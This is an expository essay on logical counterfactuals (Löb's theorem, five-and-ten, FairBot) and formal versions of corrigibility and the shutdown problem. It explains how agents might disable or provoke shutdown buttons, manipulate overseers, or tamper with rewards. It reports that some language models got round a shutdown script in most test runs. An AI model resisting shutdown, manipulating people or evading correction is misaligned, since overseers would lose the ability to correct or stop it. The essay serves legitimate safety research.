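The example depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems that contain enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable in this system, then P", it also proves P.

We trust the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so we accept that if they prove Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

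Löb's proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's methods for making sentences refer to themselves let us construct one. Suppose the system proves "if P is provable, then P". It can then reason as follows:

1. Assume that L is provable.
2. The system then proves "if L is provable, then P", because L amounts to that.
3. It also proves that L is provable, because it can check the proof of L.
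4. From these two results it proves P. So P is provable, and therefore P.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if L is provable, then P. This is L itself, so the system has proved L.
6. It can check this proof too, so it proves that L is provable. Together with L, this gives P.

### How an agent proves its way to the smaller bill

An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. The world is a short program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent has the code of this world and its own code, and it spends a fixed, long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

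"if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars"

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

This looks safe because no sensible proof would make x greater than y. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof that the agent's search will reach.
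2. The agent finds a proof in which the five pays more, so it takes the five.
3. The world pays it $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten. The second half of P has a false premise, so it is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.
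7. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the five.

(The agent's search has a limit, so a strict version of step 6 needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

Everything in this argument is true. In logic, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" means only that the agent either leaves the ten or gets nothing, and it does leave the ten. The system also proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10", and both sentences are true of an agent that takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious, since the agent takes the five because of the proof, and the proof is valid only because the agent takes the five. The agent has no false belief, so learning more about the situation won't correct its mistake.

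The example is slightly rigged, as they admit, because the agent takes the ten only by default. If it instead searched proofs from shortest to longest and acted on the first one it found, it would take the ten in this simple world. But if the world's code were long and complicated, a spurious proof could be shorter than an ordinary one, because it can bypass the code that handles the ten.

### Repairs and what they assume

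One repair, known as playing chicken with the universe, makes the agent defy any proof that it won't take a particular bill. Before it compares the bills, it looks for a proof that it won't take the ten, and if it finds one, it takes the ten at once. It does the same for the five.

To see why the rule works, suppose there were a proof that taking the ten yields nothing. It follows from the world's code that taking the ten yields $10, so together these prove that the agent does not take the ten. The agent would have found that proof and taken the ten, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, the spurious proof can't exist. The rule therefore assumes that the agent's axioms are sound, and that the agent searches longer for proofs about its own choice than for proofs about money, so that it catches every spurious proof it might otherwise use.

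This protects the agent in the five-and-ten problem but not everywhere. In Troll Bridge, a problem that Demski described in 2019, an agent can cross a bridge to gain ten points or stay where it is and gain nothing. A troll will blow up the bridge under the agent if and only if the agent's axioms are inconsistent, and the agent will then lose ten points. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing ends badly. It would then cross only if it had also proved that it wouldn't. Crossing would contradict that second proof, so the axioms would be inconsistent, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would end badly. So if the agent can prove that crossing ends badly, crossing does end badly. The agent can prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove that crossing ends badly. It stays put even though its axioms are consistent. Most people feel that it would have crossed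 safely, but the agent's rule doesn't produce this logical counterfactual.

Another family of repairs starts from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for every observation, and judges it as it would have before observing anything. In proof-based versions, the agent looks for proofs of what the world's program returns if its own program computes a given policy.

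The usual test is Newcomb's problem, described in philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 paper. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and is empty otherwise. If the predictor works by running the agent's program, the world's code calls that program twice, once to fill the box and once to make the choice. The agent can then easily prove that leaving the $1,000 yields $1 million and that taking both boxes yields $1,000, so it leaves the $1,000. But the proof has to account for every place where the agent's output matters. If the predictor uses different code that only tends to agree with the agent's, there may be no such proof, and then the theory gives no guidance. Demski and Garrabrant list combining updateless choice with logical uncertainty as a further open problem.

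Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, tries to do without proofs. Two calculators on different continents show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other, because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should think of its choice as the output of a function f and pick the action a with the highest value of

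E[utility | do(f(x) = a)]

where x is the agent's situation and "do" means that we set the function's output by hand and see what changes. The notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, in which a diagram shows which events depend on which. Their diagram also includes mathematical facts, with arrows from the output of f to every event that depends on it. When we change the output, the agent's action changes, and so does the predictor's forecast. In the five-and-ten problem, we set the output to "ten" and the world's program pays $10.

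This gives the answers its supporters want if someone has already drawn the diagram, but Yudkowsky and Soares conceded that they had no general method for drawing it.

### The missing diagram

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a journal, published his criticisms in 2018. One was that functional decision theory requires an agent to suppose something mathematically impossible, that a function f has a value it doesn't have, without explaining what would then be true. If f is built out of additions and comparisons, we can suppose that an addition, a comparison, or only the final result comes out differently. These suppositions can have different consequences for other programs that share some of f's steps, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

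The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related problem in 2019. His example involves two calculators, ours and a foreign one, that are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. The foreign calculator computes the same function as ours if its users read the minus sign as a plus, but a different function if they read it as we do, so the machinery alone doesn't determine which function it computes. This is a problem for functional decision theory because its advice depends on whether a predictor's brain or computer runs the same function as the agent.

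Defenders can answer that the agent doesn't need a fact about which function a machine "really" computes. Anyone who learns what our calculator shows can work out what the foreign one shows, however its users read the minus sign, and that connection may be enough. But functional decision theorists deny that every such connection matters to a choice. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Learning that someone smokes then raises the probability that they have cancer, but Yudkowsky and Soares agree with most philosophers that this is no reason to abstain. Defenders therefore still need a rule for deciding which connections matter.

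A more ambitious reply, that every theory of choice has the same problem, is only partly right. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the state of the world last week already fixed what a person does today, so causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause, also involves choices that could not have happened. But we can describe, without contradiction, a world in which a stray particle flips one bit and the agent's computer prints "ten" instead of "five". A second computer running the same program would still print "five" in that world. Functional decision theory requires both outputs to change together because the function itself has changed, and a world where the function has changed cannot be described without contradiction.

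Its supporters also point out that agents who leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem end up richer than agents who take both boxes. This comparison needs no impossible premises, because it is between two agents with different programs. It can show that one program is better to have than another in a given list of situations. Schwarz and MacAskill would still ask which action is rational for an agent that already has its program and is standing in front of the boxes.

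### Conditionals with impossible premises

On the standard philosophical account of such conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and Lewis counted the conditional as true whatever B is. So if an agent choosing between $5 and $10 provably takes the $5, taking the $10 is impossible, and it is true both that the agent would have got $10 by taking it and that the agent would have got nothing.

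Timothy Williamson defends this result. Suppose someone answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7. It seems false that if 5 + 7 were 13, this person would have got the sum right. But Williamson argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps, 0 would be 1, so someone who had given no right answers would have given one. He attributes our contrary intuitions to a rule of thumb that when we accept "if A, then B", we reject "if A, then not B". He thinks this rule works well when A is possible, but that we mistakenly keep using it when A is impossible.

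Daniel Nolan and others think some of these conditionals are false. In a 1997 paper, Nolan used the example of Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had done the impossible and squared the circle. If Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would not have cared. That seems true, and the claim that they would have cared seems false. Nolan adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and asks what happens in the impossible worlds most like ours. These worlds can't all obey the laws of logic, or every one of them would contain every contradiction. But if they needn't obey logic, we can't use logic to work out what else is true in them, so we have to rely on our judgment of which worlds are most like ours.

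If Williamson is right, there is no hidden fact about what the five-and-ten agent would have achieved by choosing differently. Researchers should then look for a rule that makes agents choose well, rather than for the true logical counterfactuals. Finding such a rule could become an exact problem if somebody specified the set of worlds the agents will face and how to score the agents.

Nolan's view allows for a right answer but doesn't include a method for finding it. In the five-and-ten problem, most people would say that the nearest impossible world is one where the agent's code yields "ten" and the world's code works as usual. If a second program computes the same function in a different way, it is much less clear whether its output should change too. Schwarz and MacAskill raise this question about functional decision theory.

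Andrew Critch, a mathematician then at MIRI, put "Defining logical control" first in *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), a list he wrote for mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists. They would have to define logical control before anyone could prove theorems about it.

### Programs that read each other's code

A related question did become precise. If two programs can read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, can they cooperate without being exploited?

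Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two programs can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if they can read each other's code. His program cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so a stray comment in one copy makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced FairBot, a program that can cooperate with opponents whose code differs from its own. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

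Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate. Peano arithmetic proves this from the two programs, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem, it also proves φ, so both cooperate.

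FairBot also cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates. As long as Peano arithmetic proves nothing false about what programs do, FairBot therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and Bárász and colleagues note that they need not use the same axioms.

In the FairBot theorem, as in the five-and-ten problem, Löb's theorem makes a sentence true because it is provable. But the FairBot theorem only describes what two programs do, and nobody has to use it to judge an option they reject. To ask whether a player could gain by switching programs, we suppose that the player had submitted different code. The player could have done that, so we can find the answer by working out how the new code plays.

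The same difficulty arises when we ask what FairBot should do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Neither printout can affect the other, so a causal decision theorist may say that the second program would do better by printing "defect". Critch answers that it is logically impossible for the second to defect while the first cooperates. People who accept every theorem about FairBot can still disagree about whether the second program would do better by defecting.

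### Proofs of limited length

The original FairBot may search forever for a proof. Critch studied a version, FairBot_k, that considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot_k does against itself when k is very large. All of them either answered wrongly at first, as he had, or gave an invalid argument. Most expected both programs to find no proof and defect.

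For large enough k they cooperate, by a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with itself". Suppose a formal system proves that for every k,

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

Then, if f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot_k, f(k) = k.

The proof follows Löb's but also tracks the lengths of proofs. Its self-referring sentence amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows more slowly than f. The step that could add the most length is the system's check of its own proof, because a proof that a proof exists may be much longer than the original. But the argument only checks proofs whose length grows roughly as fast as the number of digits in k. For large k, that number is far smaller than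 k itself, which leaves room for the check within the limit.

In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof. The mathematician Lionel Levine had asked it to check whether some proposed research problems were well-posed. Levine (2026) reports in *Math for AI Safety* that the model also suggested a repair and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) then proved the bounded theorem in Lean for one particular formal system. The system is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that makes one of them 0 and the other 1. Proof length is measured in symbols. Critch had left the proof system general and listed the capabilities it required, whereas Duclaux and colleagues proved that their system had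 the properties they needed. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code, and Lean checked every step. Readers still have to check that ten basic definitions match their intended meanings.

With everything this definite, Duclaux and colleagues could settle questions that Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) had left open in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. One was what happens when FairBot_k plays against its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs turns each into the other. The same swap turns any proof into a valid proof of the same length, so the swapped match has the original result with both actions reversed. But the swapped match is also the original match with the players' positions exchanged, so the two programs must choose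 opposite actions. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and its mirror image cooperates, whatever the value of k.

They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect", and had claimed that this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. If there is a short enough proof of that sentence, the program defects, which makes the sentence true because its premise is false. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists once the proof-length limit k is large enough, so the program defects against everyone. This is the same kind of spurious proof as in the five-and-ten problem, but here it leads to an undisputed theorem because the question was only what the program does.

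The outcomes of some matches remain open. Suppose a program cooperates with FairBot_k only because its own search, also limited to k symbols, finds nothing. FairBot_k then has to prove within k symbols that the other search fails, but even the shortest such proof may be longer than that. Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot_k did find one, the proof system could prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction with a proof of n symbols or fewer. To their knowledge, nobody has determined whether it can.

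It is also unclear how large k has to be before two FairBots cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but don't calculate it. They show that the number of symbols needed to check a proof grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the proof's length. If a proof had as many symbols as k has binary digits, and checking it took the sixteenth power of that number, the check would fit within k symbols only for k above about 10³². Checking may actually take far fewer symbols.

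Levine turned this into an open problem. He fixes a formal system and a way of coding its proofs as numbers, then supposes that "if P is provable, then P" has a proof k symbols long. He asks for the smallest function of k and the length of P that always bounds the length of the shortest proof of P, and suggests looking first for a polynomial bound with explicit constants. As a warm-up, he proposes writing two simple agents in a weak formal system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. Logicians who have never thought about decision theory could work on this and would agree on whether an answer was right.

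### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem is also an obstacle for an agent that wants to build a better version of itself. Suppose the agent acts only after proving that an action is safe, and it plans a successor with the same rule, the same axioms and a faster processor. Because the agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, it has to establish that anything the successor proves safe is safe.

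For each possible action, the agent therefore needs to prove "if it is provable that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that the action is safe. If it could prove such a statement for every sentence, including "0 = 1", its axioms would be inconsistent.

An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms. For example, if we add to Peano arithmetic an axiom stating that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, an agent that uses the larger system can trust a successor that uses Peano arithmetic alone. But that successor would have to give its own successor even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before, even though each is meant to be an improvement.

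Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in a 2013 draft. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post inviting comments on the draft, mentions some partial technical solutions for agents that decide by logic, and says that how a self-modifying agent should decide with probabilities remains open. Logical induction later helped with part of this problem, because a logical inductor expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. But it only assigns probabilities to sentences. An agent deciding whether to build a successor also has to compare what would happen if it did with what would happen if it didn't, and it may be able to prove in advance which it will choose.

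## Can corrigibility be stated precisely?

An agent that can trust its successor's reasoning may still build a successor that nobody can switch off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted to rule this out, along with other ways of escaping correction. They wrote that a corrigible agent must meet at least four conditions:

- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
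- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even while it modifies itself or builds new agents.

Nobody can prove a theorem about "tends to" or "manipulate" as they stand, so Soares and colleagues also posed a smaller problem about a shutdown button. An agent acts, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They have to combine the two into a single function U with five properties:

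1. If the programmers press the button, U rewards shutting down.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to cause the press.
4. U encourages the agent to build other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

None of the five formal properties is about deception in general. They cover manipulation of the programmers only as a way of causing or preventing a press of the shutdown button, so an agent that lies to the programmers about something else can still satisfy all five.

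### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Suppose a robot lawnmower values finishing the lawn at 10 and shutting down early at 0. Its owner will press the shutdown button with probability 0.4, and the mower can disable the button at a cost of 1. Its two options are worth

disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

leave it alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

so it disables the button.

We could make shutdown more attractive. If it were worth 8, the mower would leave the button alone, because doing so would be worth 9.2. But if shutdown were worth 12, the mower would provoke the owner into pressing the button. That also loses 1, but it would still be worth 11, while leaving the button alone would be worth 10.8. Soares and colleagues prove that both dangers are general. In this example any value between 7.5 and about 11.7 is safe, but the range shrinks towards 10 as the loss from tampering gets smaller.

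Suppose the mower receives a compensating reward of 10 when it shuts down, equal to what it loses by not finishing. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, and disabling it is still worth 9, so the mower leaves the button alone.

A fixed payment goes out of date as soon as the mower's prospects change, for example if the owner adds a second lawn. Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference therefore recalculates the payment for each first action a. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, the agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

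f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any utility just to make a press more or less likely.

The same theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose the mower's button is broken and repairing it would lower the mower's utility by 0.1. If the mower leaves the button broken, it finishes the lawn and gets 10. If it repairs the button, it gets 9.9 whether it finishes or is shut down, because f makes the two outcomes equal, so it doesn't make the repair. A heavy penalty in U_S for ignoring a press makes no difference, because f cancels it out. In the same way, an agent writing software for construction machinery would not spend a second making the machines respond to a shutdown command. Yet Arbital's *Utility indifference*,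 an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes the goal of this research as a switch that the agent wants to preserve, even if it can modify itself.

The formula can also reward an agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad news. For example, if an agent gets 10 when a fair coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. Then, if the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on how the coin lands.

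Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, proposed in 2016, does so by imagining that the request to shut down arrives or doesn't arrive regardless of what the agent has done. As Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, present it, the agent maximizes

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

where R_N scores normal work and R_S subtracts a penalty k if the agent keeps running after a request. The arm no longer helps, because it can't change either imagined case. The mower will also repair its button. Leaving it broken is worth 10 − k and repairing it is worth 9.9, so it repairs the button whenever k is greater than 0.1. But it still has no reason to tell its owner anything. If it is about to mow the flower bed, it can keep quiet.

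### Leaving the decision to someone who knows better

The 2017 off-switch game, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, makes a robot uncertain about what its human wants instead of using rewards to make it indifferent to shutdown. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to stop it.

Suppose the mower thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants the long grass cut, which would be worth 10 to the owner. Otherwise the long grass is a wildflower meadow, and cutting it would be worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the mower waits, an owner who knows the answer will let it continue in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 6. In general, if V is the value of the plan to the human,

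E[max(V, 0)] ≥ max(E[V], 0)

so a robot that shares the human's interests never does worse by waiting for a human who always decides correctly.

The argument depends mostly on that last condition. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the truth about the grass, and the mower thinks its plan is good with probability p, where p is above one half. Waiting is then worth 10p − 10e, and going ahead is worth 20p − 10. The mower waits only if e is less than 1 − p, which means it thinks the owner is less likely to be wrong than the mower itself is. At 60 per cent confidence, it waits if the owner is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, only if the owner is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

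This may be sensible if the mower's confidence is justified, but we want an off-switch mainly for cases where it isn't. Carey and Everitt cite proofs and examples of such agents ignoring instructions because the human is fallible or because the agent started with wrong beliefs about what people value. Soares and colleagues earlier described an agent told to maximize people's internal satisfaction. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more and has an incentive to find out, but it still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them.

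### Thornley's theorems

The best-known exact version in philosophy is in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024). He asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. This is narrower than corrigibility because, as Thornley notes, it doesn't require the agent to repair the button, accept modifications, or pass these habits on to agents it builds.

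He imagines an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change the probability of a press and nothing else. Thornley then assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.
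- It doesn't care about moving probability between outcomes that it likes equally.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. In outline, the proof is that the agent has no objection to manipulation as such, so its three actions differ only in how likely they make the outcome it prefers, and it picks the action that makes that outcome most likely.

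An agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed would be safe, so Thornley next asks how often a useful agent can lack that preference. He also assumes completeness, which means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make the agent prefer that option.

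Suppose an agent looks for facts and can find between zero and five of them in either a short life or a long one. That makes 36 pairs of a short life and a long life. If the agent has no preference between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that long life, and that long life to a short life with two facts. Each short life can therefore match at most one long life, so the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

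Another theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button, and we need patient agents for most useful work. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and gains nothing from surviving another day without finding any facts. It will then give up the 50 facts today if that prevents a shutdown tomorrow and lets it find the 101.

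Thornley's theorems show that any solution to the shutdown problem must break at least one of their assumptions, not that no solution exists. Utility indifference, for example, breaks the assumption that preferences don't depend on the available options.

### Agents that don't compare long lives with short ones

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories", or complete courses of events, of the same length. Such a mower would prefer cutting 100 square metres to cutting 90 if both days ended at noon, or if both ended at six. But it would have no preference between any day that ended at noon and any day that ended at six, even if we added a few square metres to one of them.

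*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* explains the hope that an agent's preferences between lives of equal length will make it useful, while its lack of preferences between lives of different lengths will stop it from using resources to change when it shuts down. Incomplete preferences alone aren't enough for this, because an agent with no preference between two options might still choose either. Thornley therefore proves that his condition, together with others, implies Neutrality+, which roughly means that the agent does as well as it can for each possible length of life and ignores how likely each length is.

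We then have to decide whether such an agent still pursues its goals competently. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines a training method that Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested on agents that collect coins in a simple grid. They measure usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a life of the same length. Suppose an agent can collect at most one coin in a short life and 100 in a long one. An agent that chooses each length half the time and always collects as many coins as it can will average 50.5 coins, while one that always extends its life will collect 100, but both get the maximum usefulness score of 1.

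Thorstad thinks this gives up a lot for safety, and he points out that the loss can grow without limit. But an agent that always chooses the long life might also resist shutdown to get those coins, so some loss is unavoidable if we want the agent not to care about shutdown. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. This is a difficulty for the open problem because Thornley's third requirement includes the word "competently", and the same agent passes under one definition of that word and may fail under another.

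### Thorstad's restatement

Thorstad also wants to change the problem. He asks for agents that, in some specified circumstances C, shut down when someone requests it, don't try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue goals competently. He doesn't require shutdown in all circumstances, because we may want different behaviour in different ones. A request can be any communication, not just a button press. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent about to cause a disaster should perhaps encourage people to shut it down.

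He is mainly interested in arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so he takes C to be the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to one. He argues that Thornley's theorem doesn't show that this version is difficult. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers dropping it to eating it. Thornley's agent, by contrast, considers whether to interfere with its button before anyone has asked it to shut down.

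If we add a shutdown request to the model, the request is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, so the agent may now expect a better outcome from shutting down. Thornley's theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will try to cause the button press, which Thornley's conditions forbid and Thorstad's allow. The agent may also care about people's wishes, in which case it is not indifferent between complying with a request and evading it, even if everything afterwards is the same. This violates Thornley's assumption about manipulation.

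Thornley considered training agents to dislike manipulating the button, but doubted that anyone could tell whether the training had worked. An agent that learns not to block the button might still build a decoy button, make threats, or create a copy of itself that ignores the button. We could train it against each of these, but it might learn a list of forbidden tricks instead of a general aversion, and a patient agent would have reason to look for tricks that aren't on the list. Thorstad replies that we would need to train this specific aversion only if agents were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which does not always do what he wants but will not eat him.

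Thornley and Thorstad could both accept every step of Thornley's proof. They disagree about what future agents will care about, which no theorem in either paper can settle. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish his catastrophic version, but his reply depends on agents caring enough about human wishes, and a shutdown button is meant to protect us if they don't.

Experiments don't settle it either, partly because a request can be unclear. Thorstad discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad's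 version doesn't define what counts as making a request, so we can't use it to determine whether the original models disobeyed one.

### Keeping a person in control

Carey and Everitt define control through the joint behaviour of an agent and a particular human. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could influence whether the user asks it to stop, and it could respond to such a request by opening a new chat window. They call an agent's policy "shutdown instructable" if it has three properties:

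- Obedience: if we set the human's instruction to "shut down", the agent and everything it has built shut down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human can observe, carrying on is worse for the human than shutting down.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would leave the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of zero.

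Without the last property, an obedient agent could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would never want to switch it off.

Carey and Everitt prove from these definitions that the human's expected utility is at least zero. If carrying on would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the value of shutdown. Otherwise, the human does at least as well as they would with shutdown. The human's expected utility is therefore at least the expected utility of shutdown, which is zero or more by the definition of caution.

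Carey and Everitt also distinguish following instructions from doing what the human wants. Suppose the chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. It shuts down exactly when shutting down would benefit the user, but the user has no control over it, because it still wouldn't obey if the user changed their mind and simply wanted obedience. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it would leave the human at least as well off as shutdown under every change of values and behaviour that preserves the human's vigilance.

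The definitions of vigilance and caution refer to what is really good for the human. If designers could write that down, they could build an agent to maximize it and would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. Carey and Everitt concede this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human. The definitions are still exact, since a theorist who knows the human's utility function can use them to check whether a policy qualifies. But they don't include a method for producing such a policy without knowing that function.

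### One reward or five

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) claims both an impossibility result and a way around it. The impossibility result concerns an agent that maximizes the discounted sum of a single stream of rewards. The agent can shut itself down and earn zero forever after, or tamper with its rewards so that every later reward is more than twice the largest it could otherwise earn. Some outcomes that people would consider catastrophic still earn positive rewards. Nayebi states that no single reward function can satisfy all five formal properties of Soares and colleagues in every environment with these features.

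The result depends heavily on the rewards assumed for tampering. If ordinary work gives a reward of at most 10 per step, tampering gives more than 20 at every later step, and shutdown gives zero. The result also assumes that the agent counts the altered rewards as real gains. An agent that judged the future by its original scoring rule would see no benefit in changing the numbers. And because the reward for shutdown is fixed at zero, the agent cannot be compensated for shutting down. The result therefore rules out one important kind of agent, but not every agent whose goals fit into one formula.

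Nayebi's alternative also has the assistant maximize a single number, a weighted sum of five objectives. He uses a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees everything and the assistant can send messages. In order of priority, the assistant's objectives are to wait for the human's decision, keep the switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. The higher objectives have large enough weights to outweigh the task.

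Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting scores 1 on the highest objective and going ahead scores −1, so going ahead loses 2 × 43 = 86 points. It could gain at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task, a total of 85, so the assistant waits.

Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, every optimal policy in the one-round game meets all the formal properties except the one about successors, which he addresses in a later theorem about many rounds. The one-round theorem is correct, but the assistant waits because the designer has made waiting worth more than anything else. The hard part is getting a learned objective to identify waiting and a usable switch outside the formal model. Nayebi likewise describes the remaining challenge as one of data coverage and generalization. Thornley's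 worry about overly narrow aversions also applies, because Nayebi's assistant escapes Thornley's theorem by caring whether it interferes.

| Version | What it fixes | What it proves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Three moments, two utility functions, a button | The agent won't pay to change the chance of a press | Repairing the button, obedient successors, a definition of shutdown |
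| Off-switch game | An uncertain robot and a human who can stop it | The robot gains by waiting if the human always decides correctly | Fallible humans and badly mistaken robots |
| Thornley's theorems | A button and conditions on preferences | Agents that meet the conditions often try to control the button | Repair, successors, a definition of "competently" |
| Incomplete preferences | Preferences only between lives of equal length | With other conditions, the agent ignores how likely each length is | How much lost performance is acceptable |
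| Shutdown instructability | An agent, a human and the human's true utility | The human does no worse than a neutral level | A way to find the true utility; other kinds of manipulation |
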